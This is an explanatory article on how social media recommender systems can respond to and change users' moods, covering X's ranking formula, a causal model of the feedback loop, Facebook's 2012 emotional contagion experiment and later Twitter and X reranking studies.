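# Recommender systems that change the emotional states they respond to

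## How a feed can respond to a mood it does not record, and change it

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from a large stock of posts, videos, songs or products. On social media, its output is the feed. A feed works from behaviour, such as what the person clicked, how long they paused and what time they opened the app. People behave differently when they are upset, so a feed that adapts to behaviour can end up adapting to mood, even without a record of how the person feels. What it shows can then change the person's mood, a possibility Facebook tested in its 2012 News Feed experiment, and the changed mood affects how the person behaves next.

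*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) follows the psychologist Klaus Scherer in separating emotions, which are short, intense responses to something specific, from moods, which are vaguer and last longer. The distinction matters to designers who want to detect feelings. For an ordinary feed, both raise the same problem, so "mood" or "emotional state" can refer to either. Both terms describe how a person feels during a session, whether the feeling lasts minutes or days, and what the person sees can change it.

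### What a feed predicts

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually clear view of a working feed, because the company has published large parts of its recommendation code, first in 2023 and again since. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the 2023 version. For each request the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network then took in several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement, and estimated for each candidate the probability that this user would reply to it, repost it, like it and so on. The final score was a weighted sum:

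S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one kind of action and each w is the weight X gave to that action. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. A 2% chance of a reply therefore added more to a post's score (0.27) than a 50% chance of a like (0.25). X released a new prediction model in January 2026 but still scored posts with this sum. In the weights it published that August, the weight for a reply was down to 5.0.

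The newer model uses each user's behavioural history, which includes likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. PPC Land lists fifteen reactions that the model predicts, including liking a post, reporting it and lingering on it, but none of them is a feeling.

Other platforms work in much the same way. YouTube moved from counting clicks to counting watch time and session length in about 2011 or 2012, as *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The large platforms have since converged on dwell time, completion rate, shares and comments as their main evidence of what a person wants. *Recommended Selves* (2026) distinguishes a core formula, which adds up engagement predictions, from the full ranking algorithm, which also estimates, for example, whether a post is clickbait or comes from a fake account. Behavioural history still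 carries the most weight, and mood influences the ranking through it.

### How mood gets into the inputs

Some of the most direct evidence comes from ordinary web browsing rather than social media feeds. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, asked volunteers to rate their mood, browse freely and share their browsing history, then scored the text of the pages for negative language. People who began a session in a worse mood then read pages with more negative language. This association appeared in both samples, of 164 and 400 people, but it was small (standardised coefficients of −0.08 and −0.10) and only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance each time. It is too weak to infer one person's mood from a single page visit.

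Scrolling may carry a stronger trace of mood. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers distinguished up to eight emotional states while people scrolled, and needed only behaviour, not bodily measurements, to do so. In the paper's own study, the researchers followed 21 people through 1,445 social media sessions and tried the harder task of predicting, before a session started, whether the person would regret it. Predictions based on information from the phone, such as the hour and the app used just before, met the researchers' standard of usefulness for 5 of 19 participants. Regret is a judgement on a session, not a mood, so this result bears only indirectly on whether scrolling reveals mood.

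Any feed also has a cruder trace of mood, the time of day. In *Large-scale patterns of self-reported mood and sleep across the day and week* (Mendoza, Tubbs and colleagues, 2026), 468,092 users of a brain-training app rated how they felt at login. Ratings were higher in the afternoon and evening and lower from late night through the morning. In *Will things feel better in the morning?* (2025), Bu, Bone and Fancourt found that people felt best on waking and worst around midnight. Both studies found low mood late at night, but they disagree about mornings, perhaps because Mendoza and colleagues had one report from each user and so compared different people at different hours, while Bu and colleagues questioned the same 49,218 adults repeatedly. A feed that has learned to change what it shows at midnight is therefore changing what it shows to people who, on average, feel worse.

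Machines are not very good at telling how people feel, but a feed can respond to a mood without identifying it. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* reports that phone and watch data beat chance on 12 of 15 questions about momentary states among depressed participants, but generally only with two hours of data or more. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* describes the evidence in this area as sparse and mixed, and notes that two encouraging studies never checked whether their sensor data did better than guessing each person's average mood. This is a serious problem for an app that promises to name its user's mood. A feed has the easier task of predicting clicks, and training will pick up any pattern in the user's behavior that helps with that, even if no one could tell from the pattern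 what the user felt.

The name for this is implicit conditioning: recommendations vary with mood because the inputs carry traces of it, although no input bears the label "mood". A little notation shows why deleting a mood field does not help. A recommender's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to show, given what it has observed. Write x for the inputs, m for the user's mood and π(r | x) for the probability that the policy shows item r when the inputs are x. If the system has no mood field, the probability that a person in mood m sees item r is

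P(r | m) = Σₓ π(r | x) · P(x | m)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Mood is absent from π. It enters through P(x | m), the probability of those inputs given that mood. If upset people produce different clicks from calm people, and the policy treats those clicks differently, then the two groups will in general see different things. An engineer who removes a mood column takes away one component of x and leaves the rest of the sum as it was. Such a system meets the standard called fairness through unawareness, on which a decision is fair if the protected attribute is not an input, and it goes on following mood. To stop it the engineer would have to strip the traces out of the clicks and pauses themselves, which are also the system's best evidence of what the person likes.

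The published code does not show how strongly X's own feed follows mood. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out. They sorted components into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect, and those that decide the ranking fell into the two least open to inspection. Outsiders can't see what the model that scores posts has learned to respond to.

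### The loop as a causal graph

Standard causal models do not allow an arrow from mood to recommendation and another from recommendation back to mood. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as a set of variables, each a function of its direct causes and some background noise, in which the arrows from cause to effect never lead back to where they started.

Dates solve the problem. Monday's feed can affect Tuesday's mood, but Tuesday's mood cannot affect Monday's feed. Let M₂ be the mood a person brings to session 2, C₂ their first clicks and pauses in that session, and R₂ the item the feed then recommends. The loop unrolls into a line:

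R₁ → M₂ → C₂ → R₂ → M₃ → C₃ → R₃ → …

In the graph, a recommendation affects the person's mood, the mood affects whether they click, and the click affects the next recommendation. Moods persist, so an arrow also runs from M₂, the mood in session 2, to M₃. Whether the person clicks on the recommended item depends on both M₂ and R₂, the recommendation in that session, and the click joins the history the feed uses to make later choices. If a feed can shift someone's mood within a single session, the same graph works with the index counting items instead of sessions.

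A variable's descendants are the variables reached from it by following the arrows forward. Tuesday's mood is a descendant of Monday's recommendation, and so is everything to the right of Tuesday's mood in the line.

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Mood mediates between R₁ and C₂, but R₁ may also affect C₂ in other ways. For example, Monday's feed might introduce someone to an account that they look for on Tuesday whatever their mood. Everitt and colleagues show how to isolate the part of an effect that passes through a mediator. In their example, a system shows political or apolitical posts, the posts influence the user's opinion, and both posts and opinion influence clicks. They hold the post fixed, replace the user's opinion with the one a different post would have produced, and ask how clicks would change. Any change must come through opinion. The same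 method, applied to mood instead of opinion, isolates the part of the loop that runs through how people feel.

An exogenous variable is one that nothing else in the model causes. Race is the usual example in discussions of fairness, and Everitt and colleagues use it in their other example, a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their model, a student's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their grades. A predictor that takes the high school as an input can respond to race without receiving it, just as a feed can respond to a mood it does not record. No arrow in the model enters race, and nothing the university decides will change it, but a feed can change its user's mood. Except for M₁, the mood a user brings to the first session, every mood is a descendant of something the feed has shown.

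An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the graph, this means fixing the variable's value and deleting the arrows that enter it, but keeping those that leave it. Intervening on Tuesday's mood could mean making the person calm regardless of what Monday's feed did to them, then seeing what follows. This differs from observing a calm person, because a feed's recommendations can vary with mood without responding to a change in it. For example, the hour affects both mood and what the feed shows, so the two will vary together even if neither influences the other. If someone were cheered up at midnight, a feed that reacted only to the hour would still show them the same items. A feed that reacted to their opening clicks might show them different items, since a happier person may click on different things.

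An experiment by Kelly and Sharot comes close to testing the loop directly. They randomly assigned 102 people to read two web pages, either strongly negative or neutral, and then let them browse freely for ten minutes. Those who had read the negative pages reported worse moods and then chose more negative pages, by a little under half a standard deviation. Because the experiment controlled what people read rather than their mood, the negative pages may have affected later browsing in another way, for instance by making people curious about a grim subject. The experiment therefore makes mood a likely mediator but does not prove that it was one. The study did not test a recommender, and Kelly and Sharot only speculate that algorithms trained on past behaviour might make the loop worse.

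### The two-mood example

A small model with invented numbers can be used to calculate the loop's effects. In the model, a user is either calm or upset. In each session the feed shows one item, either an outrage item (a post that stirs up anger) or a neutral one. The user's mood and the item together determine the chance of a click and the chance that the user will be upset in the next session.

| Mood now | Item shown | Chance of a click | Chance of being upset next session |
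|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Outrage | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Calm | Neutral | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Upset | Outrage | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| Upset | Neutral | 0.10 | 0.4 |

The figures are for illustration only and describe no real platform.

Suppose the feed follows a myopic policy, one that maximises the chance of the next click. A far-sighted policy would maximise clicks over many sessions. A calm user clicks the neutral item with probability 0.12 and the outrage item with probability 0.10. An upset user clicks the outrage item with probability 0.30 and the neutral item with probability 0.10. The myopic policy therefore shows neutral items to calm users and outrage items to upset ones.

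A feed can respond to a user's mood without having a data field for it. Suppose upset users always begin a session by lingering over angry replies, and calm users never do. In the click logs, outrage items will get many clicks in sessions that begin this way, while neutral items will get slightly more clicks than outrage items in other sessions. A feed trained to predict clicks will select items accordingly. An engineer who inspected its policy would find a rule about lingering, and that rule would sort users perfectly by mood. Real behavior is a noisier signal, so a real feed will track mood less closely. The last column of the table does not affect the selection, because the policy is based only on the next click and gives no weight to the user's mood on returning.

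## Facebook's 2012 News Feed experiment

The last column of the two-mood table assumes that what a feed shows people changes how they feel when they next open it. In January 2012 Facebook tested a related claim on 689,003 of its users without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University published the results more than two years later in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

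The experiment tested for emotional contagion, in which one person's emotion leads another to feel the same, often without noticing where the feeling came from. Psychologists had already produced it in laboratories. Evidence from large networks was weaker, since friends may share a mood because they lived through the same events or were already alike when they became friends. A rival prediction was that other people's cheerful posts would lower users' moods by making them feel left out.

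### The filter and its controls

News Feed already showed users only about 300 of the roughly 1,500 items waiting when they logged in, according to *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (Goel, 2014). The researchers added another filter in two parallel experiments, one omitting some of the positive posts by a user's friends and the other omitting some of the negative ones. Each user's ID number determined the chance, between 10% and 90%, that the filter would omit a targeted post each time the feed loaded. A post missing in the morning could therefore appear in the evening. The filter didn't affect direct messages or remove posts from friends' own pages.

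The researchers sorted the posts with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), software that matches text against fixed lists of words. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from the positive list, and as negative if it contained at least one from the negative list. By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative.

Positive posts were more common than negative ones, so each experiment needed its own control group. Removing 10% of a person's positive posts cut their feed by 4.68%, while removing 10% of their negative posts cut it by only 2.24%. Each control group lost a matching share of posts at random, so any difference between an experimental group and its control should come from the emotional content of the missing posts.

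The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January. In each of the four groups, about 155,000 people posted at least one status update that week. The researchers calculated the percentages of positive and negative words in each person's updates, analysing 122 million words in total. The groups had not differed in these percentages the week before.

### Small shifts in wording

Users' own posts became less positive when they saw fewer positive posts from friends, and less negative when they saw fewer negative ones. The table shows each change relative to the matching control group, in percentage points.

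| Posts the filter cut | Positive words in users' own updates | Negative words in users' own updates |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The 0.001 looks like a misprint, because with groups of this size, the test statistic the researchers report for that result (t = 2.71) corresponds to a d of about 0.01, and the same calculation gives the other three values as printed. The effects are tiny whether that value is 0.001 or 0.01.

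The psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2014), in *In defense of Facebook*, compared the experiment's largest effect to a treatment that made American men taller by a twentieth of an inch. Roughly 620,000 people wrote 122 million words during the week, or about 200 words each. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in positive words therefore amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people whose feeds lost positive posts.

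Kramer and colleagues argued that such effects still matter. They wrote that their filter was light and that many other things in a person's day influence mood. They also noted that, at Facebook's scale in early 2013, an effect of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Pew Research Center's *Facebook's experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014) made the opposing argument that with a sample this large, almost any difference is statistically significant, including differences too small to matter.

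A large total is not enough to support the argument from scale, because if each of a billion people writes a fraction of a word differently, possibly nobody is worse off. The total would be more worrying if it came from a few people who reacted strongly, and an average cannot rule that out. If only one user in twenty had responded to the loss of positive posts, those users would have cut their positive words by two percentage points, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation. There is some evidence that people differ in this way. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) followed a random sample of Twitter users for a week in September 2014 without altering what those users saw. They found signs of contagion and distinguished highly susceptible users from barely susceptible ones.

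In the two-mood example, one outrage item raises a calm user's chance of being upset next time from 0.1 to 0.6. Facebook's results give no evidence that a real feed shifts the average user nearly that much.

### People wrote less

The experiment also reduced how much people wrote, a result that is cited less often. Users whose feeds lost positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as their controls, and those whose feeds lost negative posts wrote 99.7% as many. On an average of 200 words, the larger drop is six or seven words, far more than the fifth of a word by which the emotional wording shifted. Positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones, so cutting them took more out of the feed, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop eleven times as large. The exact sizes deserve some caution because the paper oddly gives a larger test statistic for the smaller drop.

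Kramer and colleagues presented this result as closely related to the study's purpose. They explained that Facebook continually tested its ranking to show people relevant and engaging content, and described their own experiment as a test of "whether posts with emotional content are more engaging." After the public outcry, Kramer (2014), in *Facebook fights back with official response to 'emotional' study*, added that the team had worried that friends' negativity might lead people to avoid Facebook, and admitted that they had not stated their motives clearly in the paper.

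Engagement was commercially valuable because people who spend longer on Facebook see more advertisements, which, as Goel noted, brought in most of the company's revenue. Users' posts also fill their friends' feeds. On this evidence, a company that wanted more posting would have a reason to keep emotional posts in the feed, especially positive ones.

The experiment's change to the feed altered both the emotional tone of what people wrote and how much they wrote. A platform might reward its ranking system for increasing the amount people write. Such a system would learn that people write more when their feeds contain more emotional posts, and it would shift the tone of their writing as a side effect.

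The experiment does not show that people wrote less because they felt different. A feed with fewer births, deaths and holidays may have given them less to respond to. The published results also do not include clicks or time on the site, which feeds are commonly designed to increase.

Removing negative posts hardly reduced how much people wrote, so the results also don't fit a simple account in which anger produces the most engagement. But *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* cites earlier findings that political messages spread further through sharing when they express moral emotion. The emotions a feed comes to favour may depend on the kind of engagement it counts.

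### Whether the words show feelings

Kramer and colleagues inferred users' moods from word counts rather than asking them how they felt, on the ground that LIWC scores correlate with self-reports and physiological measures of well-being. Yarkoni thought that much of the effect was probably a change in what users chose to express, not in how they felt. In his example, a user who logs in to announce an awesome day at the beach sees that an acquaintance's father has just died and decides not to post, but may be no sadder.

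Later research has strengthened the objection that counting emotion words is a poor way to measure how people feel. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…*, combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings through the day. Those reports neither predicted nor were predicted by the emotion words in the participants' Facebook posts. A relationship did appear in simulations with many more observations, but in three of six models it ran in the wrong direction. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did consistently predict how the writers felt, which suggests that the posts carried information about feeling that the word counts missed.

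*The Language of Well-Being* reports a similar failure for speech. Its 185 participants wore audio recorders and rated their emotions four times a day for a week, and LIWC emotion scores for their speech showed no significant association with those ratings. Spoken conversation differs from status updates, but this study, like Kross and colleagues', makes the relevant comparison, between one person's words and feelings at different moments.

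Facebook assigned users at random, so the experiment shows that the filter changed what they wrote, even though their words are a poor measure of mood. The effect on mood is harder to infer because the published numbers are compatible with two different explanations. If the filter affected words only through mood, and the correlation between the two was 0.1, the effect on mood would be ten times the effect on words, or about 0.2 standard deviations. If the filter affected only what people thought suitable to post, the effect on mood would be zero.

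A related dispute is whether users caught their friends' emotions or only copied their tone. Kramer and colleagues argued that copying could not fully explain the results. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative words, as copying would predict, but they also wrote more positive words, even though the filter had not added any positive posts for them to copy.

Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, found a flaw in this argument. Cutting one kind of post raises the other kind's share of the feed. Of every 100 posts, an average of 46.8 are positive, 22.4 negative and 30.8 neutral. Removing half the positive posts leaves 76.6 posts and raises the negative share from 22.4% to 29%. In the control group, where posts are removed at random, the negative share stays at 22.4%. A user who only copied the feed's prevailing tone would write fewer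 positive words and more negative ones, which is what Kramer and colleagues observed.

Panger's calculation assumes that no post is both positive and negative, but LIWC can classify a post as both, and Kramer told Panger that he did not know how often this had happened. If the overlap were large enough, omitting posts with one emotion could even lower the other emotion's share of the feed. Still, the burden of proof is on those who claim that feelings spread by contagion, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish contagion from imitation or tact.

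### Consent

The public argument in the summer of 2014 was mostly about whether users had consented to the experiment. Kramer and colleagues had written that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy. EPIC, an American privacy group, pointed out in a complaint that the policy in force from September 2011 did not mention research, and that Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months after the experiment. According to Vincent (2014), in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*, the company replied that its policy covered the work with or without the word.

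*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* left the paper in place but attached a warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it, editor-in-chief Inder Verma explained that the journal follows the US rules on human subjects, under which informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases. Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow those rules. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma thought it had been appropriate to publish the paper, but was concerned that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting participants opt out.

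Yarkoni defended the company, arguing that the filter only removed posts and so exposed nobody to anything worse than an ordinary day on Facebook. He added that every feed is an artificial selection, and that web companies constantly run experiments on their users, usually to raise revenue. He thought that punishing the one that published its findings would encourage other companies to keep theirs secret. A group of ethicists also thought that the press had exaggerated the danger and might deter research, according to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*.

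In the comments under Yarkoni's post, a reader objected that nobody knew the effect would be small until Facebook had run the experiment, and asked about users who were contemplating suicide. Yarkoni answered that the rules require risk to be compared with the risks of everyday life, and that an ethics board may waive consent when the risk is minimal. He was probably right about the risk. But a board grants a waiver after reviewing a study, and Cornell's board had ruled that it was not responsible for reviewing this one.

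The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci drew the opposite conclusion from the fact Yarkoni relied on, that Facebook adjusts its feed all the time. "What else does Facebook do every day? We have no idea," she told MIT Technology Review (2014). In the same article, the privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor found the study unremarkable because advertisers and the media influence people's emotions all the time. Tufekci's complaint also applies to feeds that nobody is experimenting on. If a ranking system learns to show posts that happen to change how people feel, no researcher has planned the change and no ethics board will review it.

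### Rain in another city

A few months before the Facebook paper appeared, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, including Kramer, published *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014), a study that looked for contagion without altering anyone's feed. They used rain because it affects what people post but is not affected by their posts. If it rains in New York and the tone of posts then shifts among New Yorkers' friends in cities where it is dry, the shift has probably spread through the network.

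Economists call this method instrumental variables. For each city and day, Coviello and colleagues modelled the average emotional tone of users' posts as

y = θ + c + βx + γY + ε

where θ stands for whatever is special about the day (a holiday, for instance), c for whatever is special about the city, x for local rain, Y for the tone of posts by the users' friends elsewhere and ε for everything else. The number of interest is γ, the strength of contagion. The researchers could not estimate it directly, because friends influence each other and so y also affects Y. They first predicted Y from the rain where the friends lived. They then used only that predicted part to estimate γ, and left out days when it was raining on the users themselves.

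Their data covered English-speaking users in the 100 largest US cities on 1,180 days between January 2009 and March 2012. A rainy day cut the number of positive posts by 1.19% and raised the number of negative posts by 1.16%. Each additional positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among the writer's friends, and each additional negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones. The researchers estimated that a rainy day in New York produced about 1,500 extra negative posts by New Yorkers and about 700 by their friends in other cities.

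The 1.75 posts are a total across all of a person's friends, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the much smaller ones from the News Feed experiment. For someone with 200 friends, the total is less than a hundredth of a post per friend, so the effect on any one friend may again be very small.

Coviello and colleagues found that the next day's rain had no significant effect on what friends posted, as expected if the method works. Accounting for posts about the weather also made little difference, so people were not just passing on complaints about the rain. The estimate still depends on the assumption that rain in one city affects people in another only through the emotional tone of posts. Rain might also keep users indoors and make them write or message more, which could affect their friends in other ways.

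The News Feed experiment changed the feed, but in doing so distorted its mix of posts in the way Panger described. The rainfall study avoided that problem by leaving the feed unchanged, but its conclusions depend on more assumptions about the effects of rain. Together the studies are good evidence that emotional language spreads through a social network. However, both counted words with LIWC, so the rainfall study doesn't resolve the doubt about whether feelings spread too. It also doesn't show how much the ranking contributed, since friends saw only the posts News Feed selected.

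### What a fixed filter could not show

Some later studies come closer to measuring feelings. *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs* (2025) describes work by Choi and Kim on Instagram, in which people who viewed more positive posts had more positive and fewer negative emotions. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025), editing the images in an experimental feed changed both how participants felt and when they disengaged. Facebook's results also suggested a link between mood and engagement, but the image-editing study used artificial conditions. Everyone saw the same curated images, chosen for their emotional force, and none of the posts came from participants' friends.

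*The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026) compared users outside the laboratory who had been exposed to a news feed with similar users who had not. The exposed users' posts afterwards showed 56% more negative emotion and 63% more anger, and their overall interactivity was more than three times as high. The matching could only account for differences that the researchers measured, and people may turn to the news because something has already upset them. The study followed users for two months, while Facebook's experiment lasted one week. Expressions of depression, anxiety and stress rose sharply after exposure, then eased and levelled off. If that pattern is general, a one-week experiment is weak evidence about lasting effects.

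The main strength of the Facebook experiment is that users' ID numbers determined how much the filter removed, regardless of how anyone felt or behaved, so the difference in wording must have come from the feed. This also caused the experiment's largest gap, because the filter could not learn. Facebook set the recommendation by hand and observed what followed, so the experiment did not test the arrow in the loop's causal graph from a person's clicks to the next recommendation. Later experimenters have re-ranked the feeds of people who agreed to take part and also surveyed them, as in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which had 9,386 participants. But the researchers there also chose the ranking rules in advance.

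Facebook's ordinary ranking presumably kept running while the experiment filtered posts. If users who saw fewer positive posts began to click on different things, the ranking may have responded by showing them gloomier or more cheerful posts. Facebook could have checked this by removing the filter and comparing the posts the ranking then chose for those users and for their control group. Kramer and colleagues report no such comparison.

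## Ranking experiments on Twitter and X

In Facebook's 2012 experiment, researchers filtered posts by a fixed rule and judged users' feelings from word counts. Later researchers have studied the ranking in use on Twitter and X and asked people how they felt. They have fairly good evidence that the ranking changes which posts people see and that those posts change how people feel. They have much weaker evidence on whether mood changes engagement and that engagement changes the next ranking.

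### Angry tweets and angry readers

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a plain list of recent tweets. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

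Someone who chooses to follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The list of recent tweets also reflects those choices, so if Twitter's selection was angrier than the list, the ranking caused the difference.

Participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, and how much of each emotion the tweet made them feel. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means the emotion was rated higher for the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected.

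| Emotion | Expressed by the author | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Anger, political tweets only | +0.75 | +0.37 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |

The middle column is evidence that the ranking changes content, and the right-hand column is evidence that the content changes how readers feel. A tweet's emotion can differ from the reader's, since an angry tweet may delight someone who agrees with it. Here both differences were in the same direction, but the difference in what readers felt was smaller in every row.

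Each reader rated both their own emotions and the author's, so a reader whom a tweet had annoyed might have been quicker to call its author angry. To check this, Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the authors' emotions, and the results followed the same pattern. They had only the readers' own reports of how they felt, but these are still better evidence than Facebook's word counts.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that Twitter's selection would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test whether their rankings bring users back, and that people come back to things that make them feel good. Readers reported more happiness (+0.12), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. This prediction was the only one of the study's five main hypotheses that failed.

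The effect on readers' anger is more than ten times the largest effect in Facebook's experiment. But the two figures measure different things, because Milli and colleagues asked for a reaction to a tweet that was still on the screen. The survey also mixed tweets from the two feeds, so any anger that lingered from one tweet to the next would have affected the ratings of both feeds. The comparison between the feeds therefore measures immediate reactions and can't show whether a session on Twitter leaves someone in a worse mood.

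The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider each tweet in turn, which people don't usually do when scrolling.

### What readers said they wanted

Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the ranking's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, where the ranking had added the most anger, they preferred the plain list by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

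The researchers then used these answers to build a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those Twitter selected, and had made readers feel happier and less angry, sad and anxious. A ranking rule that takes account of people's considered wishes can therefore show them different emotions, and affect their own emotions differently, from one that predicts clicks, even when both choose from the same few tweets.

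A drawback of the third feed is that it became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about the same amount towards the other side. Milli and colleagues note that a platform could choose from far more posts, which might include civil ones from opponents.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Milli and colleagues collected one snapshot of each feed without altering what anyone saw on Twitter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They published the experiment in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes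 the same experiment in detail.

The participants had agreed to install a browser extension that reordered X's "For You" feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, such as support for political violence or distrust of people on the other side. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the experiment changed the feeds, about a tenth of the posts participants saw met this standard.

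In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of the treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that suited the reader's politics, taking them from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order. The first three of the ten days were a baseline, and the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds for the remaining seven.

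To measure feelings during use, the researchers placed short surveys in the feed as brightly coloured posts with a slider from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("extremely"). Each emotion survey asked about one negative feeling (anger or sadness) and one positive feeling (calm or excitement). Participants answered 12 to 14 of these on average.

People who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness than their controls, while those who saw more reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness. All four differences were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise, with a range of 2.1 to 8.2 points for the increase in anger. Calm and excitement did not change detectably.

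This experiment is stronger evidence that content affects mood than the tweet-by-tweet ratings are, because participants used their own feeds and were randomly assigned to have them changed or not. They also seem to have had little idea what the researchers were testing, since about three-quarters said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. But the study recruited only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds already contained some politics, and it took place at a tense point in an election year. Its results may not apply to people who see little or no politics in their feeds.

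Removing hostile posts from people's feeds cut exposure to them by 91%, while adding them raised exposure by only 23%, yet the effects on anger were the same size. The placement of the surveys is a likely explanation. In the removal experiment, the control group saw the survey just after a hostile post, while in the treatment group the survey replaced that post. In the addition experiment, the treatment group saw the survey just after an extra hostile post, while the control group saw it after an ordinary one. Both experiments therefore largely compared people who had just seen a hostile post with people who had not. The five-point difference in anger may be roughly the effect of one hostile post on someone who has just read it.

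### Whether angrier people engage more

A common explanation for outrage on social media is that anger makes people engage more, so a ranking algorithm optimised for engagement will learn to provoke it. Some evidence supports this explanation. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, found that posts about political opponents were especially good at drawing comments and "angry" reactions. Facebook, with the stated aim of bringing people closer together, had by then changed its ranking to favour comments and reactions.

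The 2024 version of the X experiment cast doubt on this account. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people used X, how long they stayed or how much they posted. The table gives the share of viewed posts that participants reposted or marked as favourites.

| Group | Reposted | Marked as favourite |
|---|---|---|
| More hostile posts | 1.07% | 5.46% |
| Its control group | 0.52% | 4.48% |
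| Fewer hostile posts | 0.46% | 4.15% |
| Its control group | 0.74% | 4.96% |

All four differences are in the direction that the outrage account predicts, but none was statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues concluded that any real effect would probably be small. That is fair in absolute terms, since the differences are at most one percentage point, but the repost rate in the first row is double that of its control group. If a doubling was not significant, people's reposting must vary a lot, and the study could have missed effects that a platform would care about.

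In the same version, participants also engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. This is harder to explain with the outrage account.

The published version seems to have moved partway back towards the outrage account. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. People who spend less time on X also see fewer posts, so they may give fewer likes without being less inclined to like what they see. The dataset released with *Reranking partisan animosity* (2025) records both the number of posts each person liked and the share of viewed posts they liked, so the two effects can be distinguished.

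Other experiments have also found little change in behaviour. In one reported by Northwestern University (2026), an engagement-based feed made users see their network as more hostile to the other party, but did not significantly change how much they posted, liked or shared. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge altered rankings on three platforms for six months. The project reports in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

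None of these experiments isolates the effect of mood on engagement, because a hostile post can also change engagement by giving readers something to argue with or by boring them. These effects can cancel out if they act in opposite directions. To isolate mood, researchers would have to change it outside the feed, for example by playing people music before they log in, and then see whether they click on different things.

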